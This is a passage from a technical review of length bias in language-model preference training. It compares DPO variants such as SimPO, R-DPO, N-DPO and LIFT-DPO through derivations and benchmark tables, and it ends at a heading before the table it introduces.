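| Starting model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
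|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| | REFA | 22.8% | 20.4% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-Base | SimPO | 22.0% | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| | REFA | 25.6% | 23.1% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-Instruct | SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% |
| | REFA | 32.5% | 34.6% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% |
| | REFA | 49.7% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

REFA's largest gains, on Llama-3-Instruct, may come partly from better labels. A Skywork reward model scored REFA's on-policy responses, while PairRM scored SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues had already found that a stronger reward model improved SimPO considerably. REFA also trained on four responses per prompt instead of two. On the Base models, where both methods used UltraFeedback, REFA's gains were smaller.

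A separate test on Mistral-Base changed only λ. Win rates improved at moderate values of λ, so the regularizer seems to help. But the answers also got longer, and the improvement could come from the added length rather than from preventing truncation.

The abstract's headline result comes from three rounds of on-policy training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between the first round and the third, the length-controlled win rate rose from 37.4% to 52.2% and the raw win rate rose from 38.7% to 60.3%. The gap between the two grew from 1 point to 8, which suggests that the answers got longer from round to round.

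### An averaged reward has a different optimum

In the derivation of DPO, β log Z(x) cancels because both responses have the same Z(x). If we divide the reward by length, this term becomes β log Z(x) / |y|, which no longer cancels when the lengths differ. LN-DPO is therefore not the solution to the original RLHF problem.

We can work out what it does solve. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r, then with unlimited data LN-DPO learns r up to a constant for each prompt:

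(β/|y|) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = r(x, y) − c(x)

Solving for the policy gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · (r(x, y) − c(x)) / β )

where c(x) takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. In DPO, two responses with the same reward gain or lose probability by the same factor. Here the factor depends on length. With β = 25 and a reward 0.2 above c(x), a 50-token response becomes about 1.5 times as probable and a 500-token response about 55 times as probable. If the reward is 0.2 below c(x), the probabilities fall by the same factors.

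Among responses that annotators like equally, averaging therefore favours the longer ones if they are good and the shorter ones if they are poor. This could make poor responses shorter, much as Gupta and colleagues predict, even if their argument for it fails.

This policy maximizes a reward per token. If we treat |y| · r(x, y) as a response's total reward, the policy maximizes (expected total reward − β × KL divergence) / (expected number of tokens), and the maximum is c(x).

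### Malladi's case for averaging

*The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (Malladi, 2024) gives a reason for averaging when another language model labels the pairs. Such models tend to favour longer responses, so the essay assumes that the labelling model's reward is |y| · r*(x, y), where r* is the reward a developer wants. It then sets r* equal to the policy's average log-probability and puts the difference between the two responses' averages into a sigmoid, which gives the SimPO loss with β = 1 and γ = 0.

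Malladi calls the derivation "hand-wavy", admits to having worked backwards from length normalization, and concedes that there is no reason to believe r* follows the Bradley-Terry model. This last gap is serious. Suppose a 300-token and a 200-token response both have r* = 0.01. The labelling model's rewards are then 3 and 2, so under Bradley-Terry it prefers the longer response 73% of the time. An averaged loss fits these labels best when the longer response's score is higher by 1, even though r* is the same for both, so the policy still learns the labels' bias toward length.

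If we substitute the average log-probability for r* in |y| · r*, the lengths cancel and the labelling model's reward becomes log π(y|x). Bradley-Terry then gives the summed loss, not the averaged one. The essay gives a good reason to want a reward without length bias, but it doesn't show that averaging recovers such a reward from biased labels.

The "infinity" in the title refers to strings that never end, which a language model can give some probability. Malladi points out that Z(x) may then not exist unless something limits length or the reward. For example, suppose the reference model has a 0.002 probability of stopping after each token, every token adds 0.001 to the reward, and β is 0.1. Each extra token then multiplies the corresponding term of Z(x) by about 1.008, so the sum grows without limit. Real systems have a maximum length, which keeps Z(x) finite, but the best policy would still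 write many answers close to that maximum.

Malladi also argues for length normalization on the grounds that reinforcement learning has long used average rewards for tasks without a natural end. A reward averaged per token cannot grow just because the text gets longer.

### What averaging did to token-weighted DPO

Huang and colleagues tested averaging in their token-weighted form of DPO. Their method prompts the starting model to pick the better of two responses, then weights each token by the model's attention to it, an internal measure of how much the token influences the choice. The weights for a response sum to one, so the loss multiplies the weighted average by the number of tokens to keep the total on DPO's scale. Without this multiplication, the loss is length-normalized.

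The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.6% | 32.6% | 6.78 | 37.6% |
| DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Token-weighted, summed | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| Token-weighted, averaged | 62.0% | 55.7% | 6.79 | 44.6% |

Averaging lowered the Arena-Hard score by more than 7 points and eliminated the gain on MT-Bench. Huang and colleagues speculate that this happened because the averaged loss maximizes the reward per token instead of the total reward. A wrongly scaled β is unlikely to be the cause, because they raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 for the averaged version. That is close to the value of about 1.8 needed to offset dividing by the average response length of about 360 tokens.

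Shorter answers might also explain the pattern. The length-controlled win rate rose slightly while the raw win rate fell, and the MT-Bench and Arena-Hard scores are not adjusted for length. If the judge favours longer answers, some of the loss may reflect shorter answers rather than lower quality.

The result comes from one model and does not clearly apply to SimPO. In the same paper, SimPO scored 54.9% on Arena-Hard with this starting model, slightly above DPO. With Llama-3-Base, it scored 47.0%, against 38.5% for DPO. SimPO's MT-Bench scores were lower than DPO's on both models, but Meng and colleagues warn that MT-Bench separates methods poorly.

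### When both responses lose probability

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* is mainly about normalization by the partition function Z(x) rather than by length. It traces likelihood displacement to the absence of Z(x) from the loss, which leaves nothing to keep the total probability of the two responses stable. Averaging over tokens does not prevent this.

The paper adds a regularizer to LN-DPO and calls the result N-DPO. Let p be the exponential of a response's average log-probability, roughly the probability of a typical token. The regularizer is

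R = λ · ( log[ (p_w + p_l) / (p_w,ref + p_l,ref) ] )²

Suppose the reference model's values are 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one. If training changes them to 0.5 and 0.2, the sum stays at 0.7 and the penalty is zero. If both fall, to 0.3 and 0.15, the penalty is about 0.2λ. The policy can still learn the preference, but it is penalized for making both responses less likely.

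This keeps typical token probabilities stable, but the probability of a whole response can still change greatly. If the typical token probability p rises from 0.40 to 0.41 for a 300-token response, the response becomes about 1,600 times as probable. The paper uses averages because raw response probabilities are tiny and very sensitive to length.

In the same paper, a few tokens also accounted for much of the displacement. With DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. Averaging reduces the effect of such a token as the response gets longer. A log-ratio of −10 lowers the average by 0.5 in a 20-token response but by only 0.01 in a 1,000-token one.

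On OLMo-7B-SFT, the EOS token was the second most common of these outliers, after the line break. It accounted for 37 of the outliers that DPO and N-DPO shared, in a sample of about 55,000 tokens. If the responses were about 250 tokens long, that would be roughly one response in six. In each case, the probability of stopping had fallen to less than a seventh of its original value, which is further evidence that preference training can weaken the stopping signal. N-DPO did not consistently fix this. Outliers among special tokens, which include EOS, rose from 37 to 58 on OLMo and fell from 46 to 36 on Mistral.

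The next table gives length-controlled win rates from the paper's two comparisons.

| Model | DPO | N-DPO | LN-DPO (λ = 0) | N-DPO, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 25.0% | 28.5% | 29.4% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0% | 9.9% | 7.3% | 8.0% |

N-DPO beat DPO on all three models. These figures give a relative gain of 15% on Llama, while the abstract gives more than 20%. The second comparison isolates the regularizer, which added 0.7 to 1.9 points. N-DPO's scores differ by 1.9 to 4.4 points between the two comparisons, so the regularizer's effect is hard to separate from differences between runs.

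N-DPO preserved general abilities better than DPO. On seven tests of knowledge and common sense, DPO lowered the average score on every model, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. N-DPO lowered it by 1.0 point on Mistral but raised it by 3.0 on Llama and 0.7 on OLMo. But N-DPO used a learning rate about three times as high as DPO's, and the comparison with λ = 0 does not include these tests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the regularizer.

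### No anchor to the reference model

Unlike LN-DPO, SimPO drops the reference model. Suppose both responses in a pair start with an average log-probability of −1. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the loss is 1.78. If training lowers the average to −3 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.09, even though the probability of a typical token in the chosen response has dropped from 0.37 to 0.05. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that without regularization towards the reference model, SimPO might reach a low loss "but degenerate".

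DPO's loss also allows both responses to become less likely, so using a reference model does not prevent this. DPO and SimPO differ more clearly when annotators are evenly split between two responses. DPO's loss is then lowest when the odds between the responses match those in the reference model. SimPO's loss is lowest when their average log-probabilities are equal, even if the starting model rightly gave the more natural response a higher average.

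Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning. They credit a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. They also found that SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model stayed reasonably small. However, they measured it on chosen responses from a held-out set, which could miss changes in the text the model itself generates.

They also suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be desirable. Gupta and colleagues argue more strongly that a reference model can permanently bias the policy. For a related loss called InfoNCA, they show that the best policy is proportional to the target distribution times the reference model's probabilities, so the reference model's influence never disappears. But the KL term in RLHF is meant to keep some of that influence.

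How well SimPO works without an anchor seems to depend on the starting model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* found that SimPO worked best on OLMo-7B-SFT with the smallest learning rate, β and γ tested. Even with those settings, its raw win rate was only 3.7%, compared with 2.9% before training and 8.1% for DPO. The small updates may have kept the model stable, but they improved it little.

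The same paper's regularizer compares the policy with the reference model, so adding it to SimPO restores the reference model as an anchor. On OLMo, this raised the raw win rate to 10.0%, but the average score on the seven general tests was 4.8 points below the starting model's, compared with 0.7 points below for ordinary SimPO. On Llama, the length-controlled win rate fell from 26.7% to 25.5% while the general scores improved, and little changed on Mistral. The anchored version also used a higher learning rate on Llama and OLMo, so these results do not isolate the effect of the anchor.

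## Can training pairs be built so that length carries no signal?

A developer can also leave the DPO loss alone and change the preference pairs, so that a response's length gives no clue to whether annotators chose it. There are three main procedures:

1. Set a maximum length gap and drop every pair that exceeds it.
2. Match the pairs, by dropping some of those in which the longer response won until it wins only half the time.
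3. Sample several responses to each prompt, treat those with similar scores as equally good, and choose among them by length.

The first two work on any existing dataset, while the third needs several scored responses to each prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan et al., 2024) cites a 2023 study by Singhal and others that tried balancing preferences in RLHF and did not find it uniformly helpful.

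### Dropping and matching pairs

Suppose the longer response wins 650 of 1,000 pairs. Matching discards 300 of those 650 (46%), which leaves 350 pairs of each kind and shrinks the dataset by 30%. Alternatively, a developer can keep all 1,000 pairs and give each of the 650 a weight of 0.54 (350/650) in the loss. The weighted dataset carries about as much information as 910 equally weighted pairs, compared with the 700 that remain after matching.

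It also matters which 300 pairs are removed. The table groups the 1,000 pairs by length gap and shows how many the longer and the shorter response won in each group.

| Length gap (tokens) | Original pairs | Drop gaps over 200 | Discard 300 at random | Match within each row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 210 / 190 | 210 / 190 | 113 / 190 | 190 / 190 |
| 50 to 200 | 240 / 120 | 240 / 120 | 129 / 120 | 120 / 120 |
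| Over 200 | 200 / 40 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 40 | 40 / 40 |
| Total | 650 / 350 | 450 / 310 | 350 / 350 | 350 / 350 |

With a cap of 200 tokens, the longer response wins 59% of the remaining pairs. Random discarding brings its overall win rate to 50%, but it still wins 73% of the pairs with large gaps. If the gaps in the three rows average 25, 125 and 300 tokens, the chosen responses are 28 tokens longer on average. Matching within each row removes this difference and also discards 300 pairs. In 160 of those pairs, a much longer response won, and some of these responses may have won because they were more complete.

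A cap is easier to apply, and it removes the pairs in which length alone tends to contribute most to the DPO margin.

The Allen Institute for AI limited the length difference between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs for the instruction-following versions of its open Olmo 3 models (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Without the limit, the 80th-percentile difference was over 500 tokens, so at least a fifth of the candidate pairs were excluded. The developers accepted some loss of performance to get more concise answers, and report later gains in both performance and concision.

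Matching can also introduce a new bias. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) built a benchmark for judge models from human votes. Annotators had picked the longer response about 70% of the time, so reaching 50% means discarding about 400 of every 1,000 comparisons, all from those the longer response won. In one version of the benchmark, balancing removed the length bias but introduced a difference in difficulty. Training data could have the same problem if, for example, a developer keeps only the clearest wins for longer responses. The remaining pairs would then be easier when the longer response wins than when the shorter one does.

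### Why a 50% split can still carry a signal

Suppose half the prompts in a set of matched pairs are requests for explanations and half are requests for simple facts. The longer response is chosen in 80% of the explanation pairs and 20% of the factual ones. It is therefore chosen in 50% of pairs overall, and the chosen and rejected responses can have the same average length. But a language model can easily distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so it can learn to write more when asked for an explanation and less when asked for a fact.

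A developer wants some of this length preference, since explanations often need more words. But annotators may also reward padding in explanations, and the overall split would not show it. Matching within each type of prompt would remove both the padding signal and the useful one. It would also require a list of types, and any type could contain narrower ones where annotators prefer different lengths.

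Reward models used to label pairs have a similar problem. After the length correction discussed earlier, their rewards still correlated with length within prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.116 to 0.035 with a correction built from 64 sampled responses to each of 293 prompts.

The right split may not be 50%. *BA-DPO* (2026) points out that length has no natural target, because a longer answer is sometimes better. It proposes comparing, on held-out pairs, how well the policy's implicit reward predicts annotators' choices when the two responses differ in length and when they do not. R-DPO removed 77 to 89% of the tokens that DPO had added, but this check showed that the policy now preferred the shorter response, so the correction had reversed the bias. Developers could use the same check on a model trained with balanced pairs.

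Even if the chosen response is longer in exactly half of the pairs, those pairs could influence training more than the other half. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared the DPO loss on 1,000 randomly sampled pairs during training, and the loss was large when the chosen response was longer and small when it was shorter. Pairs with a larger loss also have a larger weight in the gradient.

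Finally, a model can learn other shortcuts once length is balanced. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied pairs in which one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. For one pair of Olmo 2 models, the responses differed little in length, but a simple classifier could tell chosen from rejected by formatting such as bold text. Given one of each, it would rank the chosen response higher 83% of the time. For another pair of models, the figure was 100%.

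### Choosing the shorter of several good answers

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) builds length control into the selection of pairs. A model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven responses to each prompt, then scores each response up to 11 times on a five-point scale, and the method averages the scores. Let S_max and S_min be the highest and lowest averages. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 defines two tiers:

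top tier: from (1 − ρ) · S_max + ρ · S_min up to S_max

bottom tier: from S_min up to (1 − ρ) · S_min + ρ · S_max

The chosen response is the shortest in the top tier, and the rejected one is the longest in the bottom tier. Suppose ρ = 0.3 and five of the responses, including the best and worst, are as follows. (The other two fall between the tiers.)

| Average score | Length (characters) | Tier |
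|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2,400 | top |
| 4.4 | 1,700 | top |
| 4.1 | 1,900 | – |
| 3.8 | 2,100 | bottom |
| 3.6 | 1,200 | bottom |

Selecting by score alone would pair the 2,400-character response with the 1,200-character one, and the longer response would be preferred. With length control, the 1,700-character response is preferred over the 2,100-character one. The difference in score falls from 1.0 to 0.6, so the label is less certain. This procedure favours shorter responses to offset the judge's preference for longer ones, so it does not make length neutral. A larger ρ favours shorter responses more strongly.

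The paper tested several values of ρ in the fourth round of a simpler version of the method that does not train the model's judging ability. Every run started from the same third-round model.

| Selection in round 4 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 4 | 34.9% | 34.6% | 1,967 |
| Score only (ρ = 0) | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
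| ρ = 0.3 | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
| Filter at 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

This is one of the few experiments that change only how length affects the selection of pairs. Compared with selecting by score alone, setting ρ = 0.3 shortened answers by 12%, raised the length-controlled win rate by about one point, and lowered the raw win rate by four points. The paper calls the answers without length control excessively verbose, although they grew by only 5% in this round. Growth of that size could add up over many rounds.

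Simply filtering out responses longer than 2,500 characters did worse. Both win rates fell below those of the model before the round, and answers hardly got shorter. A fixed threshold removes long responses even when the prompt needs them, whereas ρ compares responses to the same prompt.

### Does balancing improve factual answers?

In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) tested length balancing on long factual answers. Their method, ACPO, has a model write 30 answers to a question. An answer gains a point for each sentence that resembles another sentence elsewhere in the set and loses a point for each sentence that doesn't. DPO then trains the model with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected response.

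This scoring favoured longer answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and shorter ones from Phi-3-mini. For the balancing test, Chen and colleagues used the five best and five worst answers to each question. They then replaced one or two of the five rejected answers with answers picked for their length, and kept the number of training steps the same.

The table gives average lengths in the training data. For each of two test sets, it also gives factual precision (the percentage of an answer's claims that are supported when checked against Wikipedia) and the average number of claims per answer.

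| Model | Rejected answers picked by length | Chosen / rejected length | LongFact precision, claims | BioGen precision, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0 of 5 | 466 / 449 | 79.6%, 150.6 | 57.3%, 83.2 |
| | 1 of 5 | 466 / 461 | 80.2%, 140.2 | 58.2%, 73.9 |
| | 2 of 5 | 466 / 468 | 81.4%, 127.8 | 59.7%, 68.0 |
| Phi-3 | 0 of 5 | 287 / 295 | 85.1%, 72.5 | 49.4%, 64.3 |
| | 1 of 5 | 287 / 285 | 85.4%, 75.6 | 50.5%, 65.4 |
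| | 2 of 5 | 287 / 279 | 84.9%, 75.2 | 50.6%, 67.1 |

The paper contradicts itself about whether the replacements were longer or shorter. The lengths show that the rejected answers became longer for Llama-3 and shorter for Phi-3, as balancing requires.

Precision rose by about two points for Llama-3, but the number of claims fell by 15% on LongFact and 18% on BioGen. Multiplying precision by the number of claims gives a rough count of correct claims, which fell from about 120 to 104 on LongFact and from 48 to 41 on BioGen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that short answers can inflate precision, since a model can leave out its least certain facts. They also write that balancing increases the number of claims, but it did so only for Phi-3, whose estimated number of correct claims rose from 62 to 64 on LongFact and from 32 to 34 on BioGen.

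In both models, balancing changed the number of claims in the direction we would expect if the original length gap had influenced the model. But the replacement answers also had less extreme scores than the originals, so the pairs changed in quality as well as length.

Labels based only on length worked badly for these questions. When Chen and colleagues trained Phi-3 to prefer the shortest answer over a randomly selected one, it made 10.6 claims per answer on BioGen, compared with about 85 before training. Precision stayed at about 43%, so writing less did not make the remaining claims more reliable. Training it to prefer the longest answer gave 97.6 claims per answer and 41.3% precision.

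The same kind of rule did much less damage in maths. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled two solutions to each problem and labelled the shorter one as chosen, whether or not it was correct. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models with SimPO. Average length fell by about 30 to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated but stayed at a level they consider acceptable. Most of the reduction came from incorrect solutions, which had been much longer, but correct ones also became 10 to 25% shorter. A model can often cut steps from a maths solution and still reach the one answer required, whereas every claim cut from a long factual answer removes content.

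### Adding a length limit to the prompt

Yuan and colleagues argue that many prompts do not determine how long a good answer should be. A request for information about a tennis player, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages. Their method, LIFT-DPO (Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning), therefore trains the model to follow a stated length limit, using prompts that begin "Answer the following instruction using <MAX_LEN> words or less."

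LIFT makes two new pairs from each original pair whose responses differ by at least 10 words. One has a limit that both responses meet, set 10 words above the longer one. The other has a random limit between the two lengths, so the longer response breaks it and must lose. With responses of 120 and 60 words, the new pairs are:

| Original winner | Limit | New winner |
|---|---|---|
| 120 words | 130 words | 120 words |
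| 120 words | 85 words | 60 words |
| 60 words | 130 words | 60 words |
| 60 words | 85 words | 60 words |

The label changes only when the longer response originally won and the new limit excludes it. The model then trains on both the original and the new pairs, so the training data includes prompts with and without limits.

Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. They set aside 223 pairs whose responses had similar lengths and made 5,954 new pairs from the rest. They report that the chosen response was longer in 1,894 of the original pairs and shorter in 1,083. The construction should therefore reverse 1,894 labels, but they report reversing 1,083, so they may have mixed up the two counts somewhere. If the original counts are right, the longer response is the chosen one in 64% of the original pairs with different lengths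 but only 42% after the new pairs are added, so LIFT also shifts the overall balance towards shorter answers.

The first test of the method added length limits to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. For each prompt, the baseline was the shortest of the answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and its length set the limit. A model's answer automatically lost if it exceeded the limit. Otherwise, GPT-4 compared it with the baseline without seeing the limit. A second test used 240 prompts, made by giving each first-turn MT-Bench question three different limits.

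Models available in 2024 often exceeded such limits. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did so on 49.3% of AlpacaEval prompts and 44.2% of MT-Bench prompts. LIFT-DPO reduced violations for every model that Yuan and colleagues trained. The table gives the AlpacaEval results. Its last column, calculated from the other figures, is the win rate among answers that met the limit.

| Starting model | Violations, DPO → LIFT-DPO | Win rate, DPO → LIFT-DPO | Win rate within the limit |
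|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B Base | 65.8% → 7.1% | 4.6% → 13.6% | 13.5% → 14.6% |
| Llama-2-70B Chat | 15.1% → 2.7% | 10.4% → 14.2% | 12.2% → 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 58.1% → 6.1% | 5.0% → 11.1% | 11.9% → 11.8% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 7.1% → 3.1% | 25.1% → 25.6% | 27.0% → 26.4% |

For the two Base models, nearly all the gain in win rate comes from meeting the limit more often. Answers within the limit won about as often as before, although each model met the limit on a different set of prompts. R-DPO reduced violations on Llama-2-70B Base only to 45.0%, even with the stronger of two penalties. A length penalty makes answers shorter in general but doesn't teach the model to follow a particular limit. When Yuan and colleagues cut the limits to as little as a tenth of their original length, the ordinary DPO model violated almost all of them, while LIFT-DPO's violation rate stayed below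 10%.

On ordinary AlpacaEval prompts without a limit, the results were mixed:

| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate, DPO → LIFT-DPO | Raw win rate | Length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B Base | 13.1% → 15.4% | 8.6% → 9.9% | 211 → 220 |
| Llama-2-70B Chat | 23.3% → 20.5% | 12.6% → 12.9% | 218 → 242 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 13.9% → 15.7% | 7.8% → 7.2% | 188 → 158 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 26.3% → 26.5% | 25.8% → 22.7% | 308 → 285 |

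Yuan and colleagues say LIFT-DPO did not degrade performance, but two of the eight win rates fell by about three points. Answers got longer for the Llama-2 models and shorter for the Llama-3 models, so LIFT-DPO does not reliably reduce a model's default answer length.

### Controlling length or removing the signal?

Balancing the pairs is meant to keep a preference for length out of the model's ordinary answers. LIFT-DPO keeps length as a signal but makes its meaning depend on the prompt. This suits applications where the developer knows how much text is needed, such as a voice assistant. It helps less when the user gives no limit, because any length bias in the original pairs still affects the default answers. Yuan and colleagues also trained only on maximum lengths in one fixed wording, which doesn't cover requests to write at least 100 words. A developer could combine the two approaches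 by balancing the original pairs before adding limits.

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026), or BPS, presents a more recent method that reverses labels without mentioning length. It starts with one response that meets a prompt's requirements and one that fails. It then writes a second prompt to match what the failing response did achieve, and reverses the label for that prompt. Each response is therefore chosen once and rejected once, so the model cannot predict the label in these two pairs from length alone and has to use the prompt.

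On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the starting model's answers averaged 1,584 tokens. Ordinary DPO raised the average to 5,920, and BPS raised it to 2,565. The paper suggests that the DPO model may write more to cover more of the prompt's constraints. BPS could limit this by balancing length, or by teaching the model which constraints each prompt contains. One of the paper's control experiments keeps the reversed labels but shuffles the new prompts among the pairs. This control has the same length balance as the full method, but its prompts don't fit the responses, so comparing the two methods' answer lengths would help separate the two explanations.

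## Do the corrections make answers better or only shorter?

A correction that only shortens answers is still useful, because readers save time and developers pay for fewer tokens. Showing that a correction also makes answers better requires evidence that does not depend on how a judge reacts to length.

A raw win rate that holds steady while answers get shorter is one sign that the answers have improved. If the judge favours long answers, a model that writes less has to improve in some other way to keep its win rate. POET did well by this measure on the two Base models, whose raw win rates rose while their answers became shorter. A falling raw win rate is harder to interpret, since it could come from the judge's bias or from missing content.

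Researchers can also compare answers at equal length. Park and colleagues chose runs with similar average lengths, while the length-controlled win rate adjusts for length statistically. Human preferences are another check, although people also lean towards longer answers. Tasks with known answers need no judge, but they cover only part of what people want from a chat model.

A judge's bias can affect whole rankings of models. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates had a 0.96 correlation with the average number of unique tokens per answer. Repetitive padding adds few unique tokens, so part of this correlation may reflect richer content.

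### R-DPO and SimPO against DPO

In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared R-DPO and SimPO with DPO in their two Base and two Instruct set-ups. Within each set-up, all methods started from the same model and trained on the same preference pairs, and the team tuned each method's settings. As before, lengths are apparently in characters for AlpacaEval 2 and in tokens for Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2 length | Arena-Hard win rate | Arena-Hard length |
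|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 1,477 | 10.4% | 628 |
| | R-DPO | 17.4% | 12.8% | 1,335 | 9.9% | 528 |
| | SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 1,868 | 16.6% | 699 |
| Mistral-Instruct | DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 1,808 | 16.3% | 518 |
| | R-DPO | 27.3% | 24.5% | 1,784 | 16.1% | 495 |
| | SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,193 | 21.0% | 539 |
| Llama-3-Base | DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 1,585 | 15.9% | 563 |
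| | R-DPO | 17.6% | 14.4% | 1,529 | 17.2% | 527 |
| | SimPO | 22.0% | 20.3% | 1,795 | 23.4% | 704 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 1,883 | 32.6% | 528 |
| | R-DPO | 41.1% | 37.8% | 1,854 | 33.1% | 522 |
| | SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 1,825 | 33.8% | 504 |

(The paper gives R-DPO's Arena-Hard win rate on Mistral-Base as 8.0% in one table and 9.9% in another. Only 9.9% lies inside the confidence interval printed with it.)

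Compared with DPO, R-DPO shortened answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 1 to 10%, changed the length-controlled win rate by −0.6 to +2.3 points, and changed the raw win rate by −1.1 to +0.3 points. The win rates have standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so two scores should differ by roughly 3 points before we can rule out chance. The threshold may be a little lower because the models answer the same prompts. None of R-DPO's changes is that large, so the length penalty had no clear effect on quality.

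The penalties in this test may have been too strong. Meng and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, while Park and colleagues had used 0.005 and 0.01 on HH. Even α = 0.05 nearly removes pairs whose chosen response is much longer, so a weaker penalty might have kept more of the useful signal.

Tests of R-DPO in the SamPO and LD-DPO papers also suggest that a length penalty reliably shortens answers but only sometimes improves them. Across the two papers' eight settings, R-DPO's answers were 5 to 34% shorter than DPO's, and its length-controlled win rate was higher in five settings and lower in three. Both teams were promoting their own methods, though, and may have tuned R-DPO less carefully.

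SimPO had almost the opposite effect. Its length-controlled win rate was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's in every setup, a gap that chance would not easily explain. But its AlpacaEval 2 answers were longer than DPO's in every setup except Llama-3-Instruct.

Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length, but two of their supporting claims do not match their data. They say that SimPO's answers on Arena-Hard were only around 5% longer than DPO's, but in their table the answers range from 5% shorter to 25% longer and average 9% longer. They also say that SimPO's length-controlled win rate was consistently higher than its raw win rate, but on Mistral-Instruct the length-controlled rate was lower (32.1% against 34.8%).

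That comparison would be a poor test of exploitation anyway, because the length adjustment tends to raise the score of any model that writes less than the baseline and lower the score of any that writes more. DPO's answers were shorter than the baseline's in all four set-ups, so its length-controlled win rate was always higher than its raw one. SimPO's answers on Mistral-Instruct were longer than the baseline's.

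The stronger evidence for SimPO is that it beat DPO after the adjustment. But SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a target margin, so its lead over DPO does not measure the effect of length normalization alone.

### Does Arena-Hard reward longer answers?

SimPO's largest gain on Arena-Hard, 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base, came with answers 25% longer than DPO's. Arena-Hard has no adjustment for length, so some of this gain may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

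CPO, another method in the same comparison, sums log-probabilities without a reference model and adds a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. On Mistral-Instruct, it had the highest Arena-Hard win rate of any method, 22.6% against SimPO's 21.0%, but its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, its raw win rate was higher than DPO's (28.8% against 24.9%), but its length-controlled win rate was lower (23.8% against 26.8%). Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard might favour longer answers because it does not penalize length.

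However, longer answers did not always score higher. CPO also wrote the longest Arena-Hard answers on both Base models but scored below DPO on each. A judge may reward extra text only when the answer is already competitive.

### What changed with better labels?

Meng and colleagues' later experiment with ArmoRM labels on Llama-3-Instruct also covered R-DPO and SimPO.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2 length | Arena-Hard win rate | Arena-Hard length |
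|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 2,000 | 35.2% | 609 |
| R-DPO | 48.0% | 45.8% | 1,933 | 35.1% | 608 |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 1,777 | 36.5% | 530 |

All three methods improved, and better labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 8 points, more than SimPO's lead over DPO in any of the original set-ups. Meng and colleagues conclude that a strong starting model and better data reduce the differences between algorithms. This is true of the raw win rates, where SimPO's lead over DPO fell from 2.6 points to zero, but its lead in length-controlled win rate grew slightly, from 4.4 to 5.5 points.

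Here SimPO most clearly shortened answers without making them worse. It matched DPO's raw win rate with answers 11% shorter, and its Arena-Hard answers were 13% shorter with a slightly higher win rate. R-DPO's answers were only 3% shorter on AlpacaEval 2, and its raw win rate was 1.7 points below DPO's, which could be chance.

In this experiment, SimPO's settings changed along with the labels. β rose from 2.5 to 10 and γ from 1.4 to 3, so we cannot tell how much of the drop in length came from the new labels and how much from the new settings.

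### Accuracy on school maths

A program can check the answers to GSM8K's word problems. The table gives accuracy in Meng and colleagues' set-ups.

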